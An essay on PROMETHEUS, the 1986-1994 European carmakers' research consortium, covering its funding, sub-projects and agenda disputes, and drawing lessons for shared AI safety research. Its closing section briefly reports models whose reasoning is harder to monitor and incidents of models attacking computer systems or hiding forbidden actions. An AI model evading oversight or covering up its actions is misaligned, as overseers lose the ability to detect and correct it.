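# PROMETHEUS and shared AI safety research: what a consortium of rival carmakers can teach frontier AI developers

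## What is a pre-competitive research consortium, and what was PROMETHEUS?

PROMETHEUS was a European research programme in which rival carmakers worked together, from 1986 to the mid-1990s, on making road traffic safer and more efficient. Suppliers, electronics firms, universities and public laboratories also took part. The programme grew out of a proposal by Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars. Commercial Motor's *Mercedes invests in safety* (11 January 1986), an early notice in the British trade press, gave its full name as "Programme for a European Traffic Redesign with Highest Efficiency and Unlimited Safety". Daimler-Benz's head of research and development said that "all competent European firms" would be invited. The partners later dropped "Redesign" from the name and changed "Unlimited" to "Unprecedented".

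Daimler-Benz believed that most traffic problems come from poor communication between road users, and it set three targets. The first was a car with computers that guard its operation and can take over completely at low speed. The second was a communication network between vehicles that would tell drivers about things outside their field of vision. The third was an information system with computers in the car and along the road. A single carmaker could have attempted the first target alone, but the network would be of little use if cars of other makes could not receive its warnings. Daimler-Benz therefore had a practical reason to bring in its competitors, besides sharing the cost.

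The programme kept broad aims, which *PROMETHEUS* (Hellåker, 1990) lists as traffic safety, economy, efficiency and a smaller environmental impact, all through modern information and communication technology. People now remember the programme mainly for its self-driving cars, but these were a small part of it at first. Ernst Dickmanns, who led the Munich university group that supplied Daimler-Benz with its computer vision, reports in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015) that senior managers in the car industry did not accept autonomous driving as an official goal until 1991, after they had seen intermediate results in Turin.

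### Pre-competitive research and its neighbours

Pre-competitive research is research that rivals do together before each develops its own products. A research consortium is a group of organisations that agree to fund, carry out and share a programme of research while staying independent. PROMETHEUS was a consortium for pre-competitive research, a term its members used themselves. *Prometheus* (1994), a conference paper that presents the carmakers' view of the programme, distinguishes pre-competitive research from "pre-development" and from manufacturing technology. By then the carmakers had founded a new body, EUCAR, to extend their joint work into those later stages. The original limit on joint work was therefore partly a choice, since the same companies changed it after some years of cooperation.

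Suppose two rival carmakers both want cars that brake automatically before a collision. In a research consortium, their engineers study together how reliably cameras and radar detect an obstacle. Both companies get the results, and each then designs its own braking system and tries to outsell the other. In a joint venture, the two set up a jointly owned company, which might make and sell the braking unit and pay each of them a share of the profit. A standards body has the narrower job of getting the carmakers to agree on, say, the format of the radio message that one car sends to the next when it brakes hard, and it need not do any research. The two companies would form a cartel if they agreed on the price of automatic braking, or agreed not to offer it before a certain year. They would then gain by competing less, at the customer's expense.

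Real programmes mix these forms. *15 Jahre EUREKA*, a German research ministry brochure (Beste, Kälke and Tschätsch, 2000), reports that Walter Scholl, who directed the PROMETHEUS coordination office, ranked the development of common standards as high as the research results. Distinguishing a consortium from a cartel takes more care, because a consortium gives rivals a standing reason to meet and discuss future technology. European competition law had an exemption for pre-competitive research, and the European Community built ESPRIT, its joint programme in information technology, on it, according to *Collaborative R&D, European Style*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The exemption also gave companies a motive to describe their joint work as pre-competitive, so the label alone is weak evidence of how far a project was from the market.

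In *High-Tech Europe*, a study of European technology programmes in the 1980s, Sandholtz (1992) disputes the common assumption that rivals cooperate well on basic science but badly on anything they might soon sell. Companies joined ESPRIT, whose research had commercial uses in the short and medium term, and they also joined schemes even closer to the market. Sandholtz concludes that commercial fears are real, but that firms have more ways to organise cooperation despite them than people usually assume. His evidence is good on who joined and how the programmes began. It is thinner on how much the partners told each other afterwards, and he was writing too early to judge the products.

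### EUREKA, the scheme behind the programme

PROMETHEUS ran under EUREKA, an intergovernmental scheme for joint research that began in 1985. EUREKA grew out of European concern about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan announced in March 1983. By 1985 the initiative's projected budget was $26 billion over five years, much of it for computing, sensors, lasers and communications. As Sandholtz recounts, European governments feared that this spending would subsidise American industry and draw away European scientists. In March 1985 the American defence secretary invited allied countries to join the research and gave them sixty days to reply. President Mitterrand of France proposed EUREKA the following month.

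Beste and colleagues describe EUREKA as Europe's answer both to the American initiative and to Japanese strength in consumer electronics. Historians at IfZ München, a German institute for contemporary history, place it in a longer period of perceived crisis, from 1979 to the mid-1980s, when European states thought they were falling irrevocably behind the United States and facing a new challenge from Japan. These fears help explain how rival carmakers could see themselves as being on the same side.

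Seventeen countries and the European Community declared EUREKA established in Paris on 17 July 1985, before they had agreed on its organisation or funding. Over the next year they settled on a very light structure. France, West Germany and Britain wanted direct control, without the European Commission running the scheme, and they wanted industry to choose the projects. The central office in Brussels had seven administrators, who kept a database and helped firms find partners.

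Sandholtz describes how a EUREKA project was set up. Companies or institutes from at least two countries first agreed on what to do, how to cooperate and how to finance it. Each then took the plan to the EUREKA coordinator in its country, who checked it against the scheme's criteria and informed the other coordinators. Once every participant had its government's approval, senior officials from the member countries passed the project to a council of ministers. The ministers in effect announced decisions that the national authorities had already made.

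EUREKA approval gave a project a government label but no money. The programme had no central research fund, so participants paid for the work themselves or asked their own governments for help, on terms that differed by country. Blackburn (1988), in *EUREKA Program Update to March 1988*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, notes that partners could tailor their disclosure obligations to their own needs. This matters for any comparison with AI because the label did not oblige the carmakers to publish what they found.

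PROMETHEUS was unusual among EUREKA projects. EUREKA's founders wanted marketable products, and its other projects included new sunflower varieties and a chemical substitute for tanning leather. Most projects were small, with 57 per cent involving only two countries in 1987. PROMETHEUS, a long-term study of the whole European road system, fits better with what West Germany wanted from EUREKA. According to Sandholtz, the Germans put environmental protection first and infrastructure such as transport second, while the French and British pressed for quick commercial returns.

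Carmakers were already doing research together before EUREKA. According to their own account in *Prometheus*, German firms had done joint pre-competitive research on combustion engines for more than thirty years, and a European committee had extended the practice to other vehicle technology since the late 1970s. The paper calls Daimler-Benz's initiative "a kind of evolution". Cerritos College's *European ITS Program*, a short teaching text, says the companies took their inspiration from EUREKA. Both accounts can be right, since EUREKA gave companies that were used to working together a political occasion and a route to national funds.

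The state of Europe's roads was a further motive. *Observations on European Advanced Traveler Information and Traffic Management Systems* (Yim and Ygnace, 1993) reports that the European Community had 120 million cars, that ownership was rising by 4 per cent a year, and that there was too little public money to build enough motorways. During the 1980s there were more than 50,000 fatal accidents and 1.7 million injuries a year. The Community decided to use information technology to get more out of its existing roads, and in 1988 it adopted its own research programme, DRIVE. DRIVE coordinated closely with PROMETHEUS but dealt more with standards, travellers' behaviour and the introduction of new systems, while PROMETHEUS concentrated on the vehicle.

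### Dates, members and cost

Published accounts of PROMETHEUS disagree on nearly every basic number. Most of the conflicts have a simple explanation.

Sources give different start dates for PROMETHEUS. *Prometheus* dates Daimler-Benz's initiative to 1985, while Yim and Ygnace, like Beste and colleagues, date the programme from 1986. *European Eureka Project*, from the University of Portsmouth, one of the participants, gives 1987 to 1995. German grant records explain the different start dates. The programme opened with a definition phase, in which the partners worked out what to study. *TV 8627E/3*, a record from Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large applied-research organisation, covers this phase for the artificial intelligence sub-project in 1986. A second Fraunhofer record, *ITM8702 /0*, continues it to 30 November 1987. An author who counts the planning will therefore write 1986, and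 one who counts from the start of a particular partner's work may well write 1987.

The same difference explains why some sources say the programme lasted eight years and others seven. CAISOR's *Prometheus Project* (2005), by a Swedish group that took part, gives seven, which fits a count from 1987 to 1994. The carmakers showed their final results near Paris in the autumn of 1994, and their own paper says the programme finished at the end of that year. The later end date of 1995 may refer to when the remaining contracts closed. The best-supported dates for the joint programme as a whole are 1986 to 1994.

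The number of members depends on what one counts as a carmaker. Cerritos College gives a dozen companies. Sandholtz gives thirteen as of 1987 and says that Ford and General Motors were not among them. The carmakers' own 1994 paper also gives thirteen. Yet the University of Portsmouth lists Ford and Opel, General Motors' German subsidiary, as partners in the project, along with Porsche, Jaguar and SEAT. The American-owned firms may have joined after 1987, or they may have worked on particular projects without belonging to the core group. The university also compiled its list late, since it includes Stellantis, which was formed in 2021. Higher counts, which go up to 18, probably add subsidiaries, separate brands or late arrivals. Thirteen is the preferable figure because both an independent scholar and the companies themselves give it.

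Sources also differ slightly on the number of countries. Blackburn lists five: West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Sweden. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, refers to carmakers from six countries in *State aid for Italian companies participating in the EUREKA-PROMETHEUS project*.

Accounts that credit PROMETHEUS with more than 600 commercial members are almost certainly mistaken. In Sandholtz's book, the figure of 600 refers to EUREKA as a whole. By November 1985, when only ten projects had been announced, the European Commission had a list of some 600 enterprises that had expressed an interest in EUREKA. Beste and colleagues also put the number of PROMETHEUS scientists at about 600, which may have added to the confusion. The programme was large, but its core was a small group of companies.

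The most often quoted figure for the cost of PROMETHEUS is €749 million. The amount is plausible, since Beste and colleagues give more than one billion German marks (over €511 million at the rate later used to convert marks to euros) and Cerritos College gives $700 million. Carmakers paid about two-thirds of the total and governments the rest, so the University of Portsmouth is wrong to describe the €749 million as funding from the EUREKA member states.

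Blackburn's 1988 list gives a figure for PROMETHEUS far outside this range, at 15.5 million European Currency Units (the forerunner of the euro) over 96 months. The money most likely covers only the definition phase, although the duration is that of the full programme. The list's entry for JESSI, a joint project on microchips, supports this reading. It gives 3.6 million units for twelve months, although by September 1988 the project's partners were planning to spend about $2 billion.

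### From carmakers to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, often called AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A safety researcher might test whether a model will help a user build a weapon, or look for ways to tell whether a model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use. Capabilities research is meant to make the systems more capable. The two can be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

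Frontier developers compete with one another, as the carmakers did, and a safety problem that one finds may well exist in the others' models. Joint safety research is therefore an obvious idea, and PROMETHEUS is a well-documented case of rivals running a joint programme for eight years. It was open to competent firms, had a government label but no central fund, let the partners set their own disclosure rules, and stopped before product development. Its members also had decades of practice in joint research and a shared fear of foreign competitors. Which of these features could AI developers adopt, and which worked only because the members were European carmakers in the 1980s?

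## How was PROMETHEUS steered, divided and paid for?

Only motor manufacturers based in EUREKA countries could be members of PROMETHEUS, as Peter Bottomley, a British transport minister, explained in a written parliamentary answer in February 1987 (Hansard, 1987). Suppliers could not join in their own right. An electronics firm could do a great deal of the work as a carmaker's subcontractor, and the carmaker did not have to disclose the details of the arrangement. France had three companies in the programme and West Germany had four. In Britain, a single firm, Gaydon Technology, acted for Austin Rover, Jaguar and Rolls-Royce.

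The rule meant that only a small number of parties had to agree on anything. It also left out the companies that would make most of the sensors and radios. The carmakers seem to have reconsidered this, because in their 1994 paper, *Prometheus*, they planned for suppliers to "join in more actively from the beginning" in PROMOTE, the four-year successor programme.

### The steering committee and the board meetings

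A steering committee oversaw the seven sub-projects. The sources consulted do not name its members or record what it voted on, but they describe other bodies at the top. Bottomley mentioned a council of the companies and their five governments. *Prometheus Pundit* (1989), a Sunday Times motoring column, reported a meeting in Munich early that year, which Daimler-Benz described as a progress report to the project's "board of management". Dickmanns calls the 1991 gathering in Turin the second Board Members' Meeting, so Munich was probably the first. Another, in Paris on 18–20 October 1994, closed the programme.

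Most likely, senior executives met every two or three years to judge results and set goals, the steering committee directed the work between those meetings, and the council kept the governments involved. The three bodies may have shared members.

The best-documented decision at this level is the acceptance of autonomous driving after the Turin meeting, where the executives saw working vehicles. On Fiat's test site, a seven-ton Daimler-Benz van kept to its lane, followed another car at up to 60 km/h, and stopped when that car did. Other teams showed vehicles that also used radar and laser sensors. Dickmanns credits these demonstrations with the change of policy. He had built much of the van's vision system and so had an interest in that account, but he cites a 1995 review by other authors for the date.

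Daimler-Benz remained the principal coordinator, according to the Sunday Times. The programme's office was in Stuttgart, the company's home city, and issued papers on the functions the partners wanted to develop and on the programme's place in EUREKA.

Planning took more than two years, starting with the definition phase on 1 October 1986. Daimler-Benz told the Sunday Times that the partners had spent 1987 defining the programme and 1988 discussing how to carry it out, and that "research proper" would start in 1989. Some groups had started earlier. In March 1989, *Prometheus. Final Report for the Launching Phase of PRO-ART* (Nagel, 1989) already described German work on machine vision and obstacle avoidance.

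### National branches

Below the European level, each country ran its own branch. In Germany the federal research ministry took charge and had the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft accompany the projects, according to *Zum Stand der autonomen optischen Fahrzeugführung, ein Blick ins PROMETHEUS-Forschungsprogramm* (Leonhard, 1992), a lecture by an engineer who worked on one of the projects. In Britain the transport department worked on traffic systems and route choice, which tied in with its own route-guidance scheme, AUTOGUIDE, while the industry department provided grants. The departments also consulted the Science and Engineering Research Council. The Swedish branch had its own directors, who changed its course halfway through the programme, according to CAISOR.

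This arrangement exposed the programme to national politics. In May 1989, *Motion till riksdagen 1988/89:T28* (Werner, 1989) asked the Swedish parliament to end all state involvement in PROMETHEUS and in the European Community's DRIVE programme. Lars Werner and his co-signatories belonged to a small left-wing party that wanted the money for railways and public transport. They complained that the government had never properly explained what its road administration and its information technology delegation were doing in the carmakers' project. Parliament had recently rejected similar motions from the party, arguing that PROMETHEUS was meant to improve road safety and that Sweden ought to follow research abroad. If the motion had passed, Sweden's public contribution would have ended regardless of the steering committee's views.

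### The seven sub-projects

The partners divided the research into seven sub-projects, and more than forty research establishments helped to draw up the plan.

| Sub-project | Kind of research | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-CAR | Industrial | Driver assistance by computers in the car |
| PRO-NET | Industrial | Communication between vehicles |
| PRO-ROAD | Industrial | Communication between vehicles and the roadside |
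| PRO-ART | Basic | Methods of artificial intelligence |
| PRO-CHIP | Basic | Special-purpose microelectronics for vehicles |
| PRO-COM | Basic | Methods and standards for communication |
| PRO-GEN | Basic | Traffic scenarios for assessing and introducing new systems |

The three industrial sub-projects match the three targets Daimler-Benz announced in January 1986. In PRO-CAR, individual companies worked on individual problems. *Improved driver information and driver assistance* (Hamm, De Charentenay et al., 1990) describes a BMW system that monitored the course and surface of the road and calculated how the car should be steered. If the driver did something different, the steering wheel became stiffer, but the driver could always overrule it. Porsche worked on detecting how much grip the road offered, and Peugeot built prototypes. The long-term aim was a complete "co-pilot" with its own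 sensors, controls and way of communicating with the driver.

PRO-NET was to let computers in different cars exchange information, so that a driver would know about a hazard before it came into view. The University of Portsmouth calls this "electronic sight". In PRO-ROAD, equipment along the road would send information to the driver or the car's computer and help the authorities manage traffic.

PRO-ART covered the methods a car would need to interpret its surroundings and act on them. Nagel's list for Germany includes machine vision, basic driving manoeuvres, the planning of a car's actions, and models of drivers that engineers could use to design better controls. PRO-CHIP dealt with the hardware and had 49 projects by 1990, according to Hamm and colleagues. Better hardware was clearly needed, because in the late 1980s a computer vision system filled racks in the back of a large van, which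 also carried a generator of almost ten kilowatts to power it. The Munich group and Daimler-Benz later solved much of this problem with the transputer, a commercial European microprocessor designed to work in networks.

Communication researchers had their own assembly, the European Prometheus Communications Group. The University of Portsmouth contributed *mobile transmission techniques* (1987) to its general meeting on 7 and 8 October 1987. The group probably belonged to the PRO-COM sub-project, which Calandrino's *Telematics and transportation safety management* later reviewed. PRO-GEN studied how the new systems would affect traffic as a whole, and so how to evaluate and introduce them.

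The sources identify the leader of only one sub-project, PRO-GEN. It was led by Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, a government body. Bottomley was very probably referring to this work when he said his department was coordinating research teams in five countries on traffic systems. Nagel reported on PRO-ART for Germany, which suggests that he coordinated the German part, but not that he headed the whole sub-project. For the industrial sub-projects, the sources show which companies did particular work but not which of them was in charge.

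### From a concept to a demonstrator

The industrial side also had function groups and thematic working groups. A function group designed an application, such as a way for cars to coordinate their movements, and the corresponding thematic working group assessed it. Kemeny (1990), in a paper on design methods also called *Prometheus*, follows one application, which he calls cooperative control, through this process. It appears to be the forerunner of what the partners later showed as cooperative driving.

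The function group worked from the top down. It began with a strategy concept, a statement of what the cars should do for one another. It then set a technical baseline, looked for the critical areas where the idea might fail and considered possible solutions.

The analysis produced requirements for a positioning system and a communication device. The application needed both. If a car brakes hard just beyond the top of a hill, for example, a car coming up behind it must receive the warning in time to slow down, and its equipment must determine that the braking car is ahead and not on the opposite carriageway. If either device is unreliable, drivers will get false alarms or no alarm at all, so the engineers based the specifications on reliability and safety criteria. A Cooperative Control Task Force issued specifications in May 1990 at Sophia-Antipolis in France. Kemeny also drew on functional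 requirements that DRIVE's office for building consensus had published in Brussels two months earlier, so the carmakers were not writing the rules entirely by themselves.

The partners then ran simulations, using software that they could reconfigure for different technical concepts, and put drivers in the simulator to see how they responded to the new system in various traffic conditions. The final tests, on test tracks, used a Common European Demonstrator, a working system that the programme presented as a joint result. Standards were to follow, in cooperation with governments and European authorities. Cooperative driving was the fourth demonstrator at the closing meeting in 1994.

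Kemeny's paper, written four years before that meeting, describes how the process was supposed to work. It is good evidence of the design method but weaker evidence that every application went through all the stages.

### What the partners did together and what each built alone

Cooperative driving required a shared specification because a BMW had to be able to process messages from a Renault, but distance-keeping cruise control did not, because a car can measure the gap to the vehicle in front with its own sensor. In July 1993, a minister described this system, known in the programme as autonomous intelligent cruise control, as automatically adjusting a car's speed and following distance (Hansard, 1993). He said it was intended for the driver's comfort and convenience, and that his department was assessing the safety of systems emerging from PROMETHEUS.

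This application was also a Common European Demonstrator, but Daimler-Benz took its own version further. A Mercedes-Benz press release, reprinted in Automobile and American Life's *The Prometheus Project* (2016), says that when an infrared sensor detected a slower object ahead, the car braked until it was at a safe distance. Daimler-Benz developed the idea under the name Traffonic, switched to radar sensors, and eventually sold such a system as DISTRONIC. The release clearly describes the work after the infrared version as the company's own, even though the company has an obvious reason to advertise its product's link to a famous research programme.

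In computer vision, each carmaker worked with chosen research groups. According to Dickmanns, these teams selected their topics so that together they covered the whole range of promising sensors and methods. Daimler-Benz worked with Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and with those of Professors Nagel and von Seelen.

For the final demonstration, Daimler-Benz and the Munich group converted two second-hand Mercedes saloons, one for each partner. The university wrote the vision software, which ran on a network of up to 60 transputers, and designed and built the moving mounts for the forward- and rear-facing cameras. Daimler-Benz installed the measuring and control equipment in both cars. The company's car also had side-facing cameras, which the Munich software did not use. The programme counted both vehicles as Common European Demonstrators, although one carmaker and one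 university had done nearly all of this work.

A separate team from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Braunschweig also taught a vehicle to follow lane markings with a camera. Leonhard describes a small camera in the middle of the windscreen that covered the road from 5 to 25 metres ahead and delivered a complete picture every 40 milliseconds. A network of transputers found the edges of the markings, estimated the vehicle's position in the lane and calculated the steering angle. The team ran its minibus on test tracks at up to about 120 km/h. The Ruhr University in Bochum worked with the team on the accelerator and brakes.

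So two German carmakers were paying for similar research at the same time, with the same type of processor. Leonhard knew of projects with similar aims inside and outside PROMETHEUS, but added that most concentrated on other aspects. Some duplication may have been useful, since nobody knew which method would work. Dickmanns speaks of "a fertile competition" among the participants. The teams could compare progress at internal PRO-ART conferences and at workshops, including one on collision avoidance in Coventry in October 1990.

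Across these cases, the joint work was mainly planning, writing specifications for systems that had to communicate, running shared tests and meeting regularly. Each vehicle or device usually came from a single carmaker and its chosen partners.

### Who paid

According to CAISOR, "each participating country pays its own way", so the €749 million was the total of many separate budgets. If governments paid a third, they contributed about €250 million over eight years.

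According to CORDIS, the Italian authorities, for example, proposed a national grant of 7,287.7 million lire to four companies for the second phase of the programme. This would cover about 34 per cent of the eligible costs of 21,336 million lire, and the companies would have to pay the rest.

The European Commission had to approve the aid, although it provided none of the money, because its job was to stop governments from using subsidies to give their own firms an unfair advantage. The rules for the motor industry had recently become stricter. From 1 January 1989, a government had to notify the Commission in advance of any aid to a vehicle manufacturer for a project costing more than 12 million European Currency Units, or about £8 million (Hansard, 1989). At roughly 1,500 lire to the unit, the Italian project cost about 14 million units, so the rule would have applied if one of the four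 companies was a vehicle manufacturer.

Britain paid a similar share. In March 1993 a minister told the House of Lords that British industry had so far received £4.5 million of government money towards a PROMETHEUS budget of £12.6 million, or 36 per cent. The money came from the industry department's support for innovation (Hansard, 1993). Small firms could get better terms. According to another answer in Hansard, they might receive half the cost of a feasibility study before a EUREKA project, and a higher rate of grant for taking part in one.

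The University of Portsmouth received £513,450 in three instalments between 1987 and 1993 for work on PRO-NET and then PRO-ROAD. At the exchange rate implied by the 1989 answer, that was about 770,000 European Currency Units, or a thousandth of the programme's total cost. The money most likely came from British public funds, because Bottomley had said in 1987 that universities were doing preliminary studies with government support.

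The British and Italian budgets together come to about 33 million European Currency Units, less than 5 per cent of the headline figure. The Italian sum covers only one phase and four companies, and the British one stops in March 1993. Even so, most of the cost must have arisen elsewhere, presumably in Germany, France and Sweden, or the total includes company spending that did not appear in grant applications. A Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft record lists the definition phase of PRO-ART under a German federal funding programme for road safety, whereas the British work was funded as innovation support.

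The carmakers negotiated with the Commission and supported the creation of DRIVE, through which the Community later paid for parts of PROMETHEUS. DRIVE's second phase had a Community budget of about £90 million for 1991 to 1994, but this covered 57 projects, many of them on public transport, freight and traffic management.

Separate budgets suited the rivals, because no carmaker had to pay for a competitor's engineers. But they also limited the steering committee, which had no research fund to reward a productive team or move resources between countries. It therefore had to rely on persuasion and on the companies' wish to have something to show at the next board meeting.

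### Ownership, confidentiality and late entry

The sources consulted do not include the partners' agreement on ownership of results. It is therefore unknown who owned an invention that engineers from two carmakers made together, whether one member could use another's patents, or whether a university needed a company's permission to publish.

EUREKA's general rules left both disclosure and late entry to the participants. Blackburn explains that a new partner could join an existing project only if the current partners agreed. If Ford and Opel did join PROMETHEUS after 1987, the European carmakers must have agreed to it.

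In practice, university researchers were evidently free to publish a good deal, including work they had done with a carmaker. Leonhard's colleague in Braunschweig wrote interim reports for PRO-ART from 1989 to 1992, and the two men described their vehicle in an American engineering journal in 1992, while the programme was still running. Dickmanns's group presented the design of its vision system at public conferences in 1993 and 1994, though his 1987 review of the state of the art for PRO-ART had only "limited distribution". The sources contain no comparable evidence on how much Daimler-Benz told its rivals about Traffonic, or BMW about its steering system.

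Research groups could leave before the programme ended. The Swedish group behind CAISOR withdrew from all but a small part of the work when its national branch changed direction. Portsmouth's participation ended in the early 1990s, although the European programme continued.

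## Who set the research agenda, the carmakers or the universities?

Universities and public laboratories did much of the basic research in PROMETHEUS, but the carmakers had founded the programme and paid for most of it. Researchers in Britain in 1987, and in Sweden a few years later, objected to the agenda but failed to change it. In Germany, however, a university group persuaded the carmakers to adopt a goal of its own.

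### The pedestrian dispute of 1987

Some British universities complained in 1987 that the programme's industrial focus neglected important safety questions, such as how to protect pedestrians. New Scientist reported the dispute on 29 October. The Transport and Road Research Laboratory, the government body that led the PRO-GEN sub-project on traffic scenarios, sided with the companies and said research should "in some way, further the aims of the vehicle companies".

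The complaint came near the end of the definition phase. Once that phase ended, a new topic would probably have had to replace one the partners had already agreed on.

Ministers had commercial aims too, which may explain why a government laboratory with no cars to sell made the companies' aims the test. Peter Bottomley, the transport minister, told parliament that February that it was "a primary objective" of his department and the industry department that British firms should get the greatest technological and commercial benefit from EUREKA projects, according to Hansard. His department's own research interest was in route guidance. Neither aim required any work on pedestrians. A university could have used the words "in some way" to argue that carmakers would one day sell a pedestrian detector, but it would still have had to show a benefit to the companies first.

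The carmakers' public statements suggest that the universities had a point. In April 1989 the Sunday Times described the programme's immediate safety task as surrounding the car with ultrasonic, radar or infrared beams to measure the distance and speed of other vehicles. Its examples were a parked lorry in fog and a driver who pulls out to overtake when there is no room. Ulrich Seiffert, a research chief at Volkswagen, told the paper that electronic control could double or treble the capacity of motorways, which pedestrians may not use. One motoring column is thin evidence for a programme of this size, but none of the demonstrators at the closing meeting in 1994 had pedestrian protection as its stated subject either. Better night vision or collision avoidance might still have helped people on foot.

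Neglecting pedestrians also made Daimler-Benz's own target harder to reach. In 1986 Werner Breitschwerdt, who chaired its board of management, had set the goal of halving road casualties before 2000. Much later, CORDIS's *Protecting the unprotected* put the share of European vehicle accidents that involve pedestrians at 19 to 38 per cent, depending on the place. If pedestrians made up a similar share *p* of casualties in 1986, and the programme did nothing for them, all other casualties would have had to fall by 0.5/(1 − *p*) to halve the total. That is 62 per cent at the lower share and 81 per cent at the higher one. The calculation is rough, because accidents are not the same as casualties, but the universities could have used it to defend their topic by the carmakers' own standard.

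Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had only recently come on the market when the research project described in Chalmers' *Proactive Safety for Pedestrians and Cyclists (PROSPECT)* began in 2015, about twenty years after PROMETHEUS ended. Chalmers, a Swedish technical university, credits progress in video and radar for these systems, which supports the defence that the carmakers lacked the necessary technology during PROMETHEUS. In 1987 a vision computer filled the back of a van. Pedestrians are also harder to detect than motorway lane markings, which are bright lines in a predictable place, because they change shape while walking and may turn in any direction.

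Hardware therefore explains part of the delay, and perhaps most of it. Still, a basic research programme is a natural place to work on a problem that current hardware cannot solve. PROMETHEUS was not unusual in favouring motorways, either. *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles* (2021), which draws on interviews with sixteen human factors specialists, notes that research on automated driving had mostly concerned highways for decades.

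### The Swedish change of course

The Linköping University group that CAISOR represents joined PROMETHEUS to work on "high-level" autonomy. The term usually refers to deciding what to do, such as whether to overtake, as opposed to holding the car in its lane. At the half-time review, the directors of the Swedish branch redirected the work towards "very short-term goals", in CAISOR's words. The group then "preferred to withdraw" and kept only a minor role.

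The seven-year PROMETHEUS programme ended in 1994, so its midpoint fell in 1990 or 1991. In a 1990 conference paper, Jan Hellåker of Volvo told engineers that the team was well on the way to designing Europe's integrated road traffic system "for the next century". It is easy to state large ambitions in a conference paper, so the directors' decision about what to work on is better evidence of Swedish priorities.

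The directors' reasons for changing course are less clear. They may have represented the carmakers, the Swedish authorities or both. Volvo and Saab had an obvious interest in technology they could soon put into cars. The authorities also had reason to want quick results, since a party in parliament had tried in 1989 to end the state's involvement. CAISOR's account is only a few sentences long, and the group that left wrote it more than ten years later. A director might have replied that high-level autonomy was of little use until cars could see the road reliably.

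The programme was later studied at the same university. Juhlin's doctoral thesis, *Prometheus at the wheel* (1997), in Linköping's arts and science series, examined "representations of road transport informatics", that is, of the use of information technology in road traffic.

Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich also wanted autonomous vehicles, but here the carmakers' senior managers accepted the goal, in 1991, after the demonstrations in Turin. They adopted this long-term aim at about the time that the Swedish directors abandoned one. The two decisions could coexist because each country paid for its own research.

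The Munich group had Daimler-Benz as a close partner and could show executives a van that drove itself. A program that plans manoeuvres is much harder to demonstrate, because it depends on cameras and software that can already recognise the other traffic. So university researchers could change the carmakers' minds, but it helped to have something to show board members on a test track.

### The carmakers' case

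The carmakers were paying about two-thirds of the cost and needed results they could use. Their casualty target made this more urgent. A safety system saves few lives until many cars have it, and drivers keep their cars for years, so the companies had to sell new systems well before 2000 to reduce casualties much by then. Research that would take fifteen years to produce results could not help them meet the target.

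There is also evidence that industrial influence can make research more useful. In the early 1990s the Swedish state and the vehicle industry started a joint research programme, separate from PROMETHEUS, to which each initially contributed 30 million kronor a year. Faugert, Arnold and colleagues, who evaluated the programme, found that its most important effect was to strengthen research capacity inside the companies. The companies hired people with research training and became more interested in outside results and better able to use them in development work. They also cooperated better with universities, and the programme helped Volvo's car business and Saab keep centres of expertise within the foreign groups that owned them. A university that works without industrial partners may keep its freedom but find that no company has anyone who can apply its results.

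Swedish researchers and companies continued to argue about who should be in charge. A research agenda for automated transport, published by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, argued that a later national vehicle programme was not open because the car industry was "in the driver's seat". It called for information technology and telecommunications companies, universities and public bodies to take part on equal terms. The agenda's supporters included Linköping University and three vehicle makers, Volvo Cars, AB Volvo and Scania. The companies may not have agreed with all of it, but their support suggests that they saw some value in a broader programme.

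### How the power to renew funds shapes research

Researchers in PROMETHEUS depended on short grants. The German definition phase of PRO-ART, the artificial intelligence sub-project, needed two in succession. According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the first was for road safety and the second came from a programme for recognising writing and images. The University of Portsmouth also received its money in instalments. Whenever a grant ended, someone had to decide whether to continue the work and by what standard to judge it.

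Suppose a university group can either build a device that warns drivers when they drift out of their lane, which will take two years, or develop a car that copes with a crowded city street, which will take ten. The funders will review the work in year four. By then the first project will have produced a working device, and the second will have produced some papers and half-finished software. If the reviewers favour what a carmaker can soon use, the group is safer choosing the lane warning, even if it believes the city project would save far more lives. The review therefore affects the group's choice in year one, even though nobody has forbidden the city project.

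In this way, whoever controls renewal at mid-term also comes to control how long-term the programme's research is. They have less control over the researchers, who can leave if they have other funding or other work, as the Linköping group did. But these departures also change the programme, because the people most committed to long-term research are the most likely to leave.

A longer grant would not by itself have helped pedestrians, because they were not the carmakers' customers. Someone who buys a car benefits from a system that protects its occupants, but a pedestrian detector mainly benefits strangers who have paid nothing. Some buyers do care about strangers, and a government can require pedestrian protection or reward it in safety ratings. Without such pressure, a company will earn less from protecting people outside the car than the protection is worth to those people.

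The time horizon and the choice of whom to protect are therefore separate problems. A ten-year programme could have gone on neglecting pedestrians if all its projects had to further the vehicle companies' aims, and a two-year project could have worked on pedestrian safety if its funders had insisted. Public authorities paid about a third of the cost of PROMETHEUS, so they could have insisted, but in Britain they chose to pursue commercial benefit.

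### A shorter horizon for interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside an AI model. A model produces an answer by computing with long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand this computation fully, by breaking a model down into components and working out how they interact. Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan and hoped that researchers would reach it before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

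On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that over the previous year the team had shifted its focus to research likely to help safety work either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that developers can rely less on reading what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of bad intentions. But Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing the steps down. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its own and other companies' models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Meanwhile, the old goal had proved difficult, and translating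 activations into ordinary language was going well.

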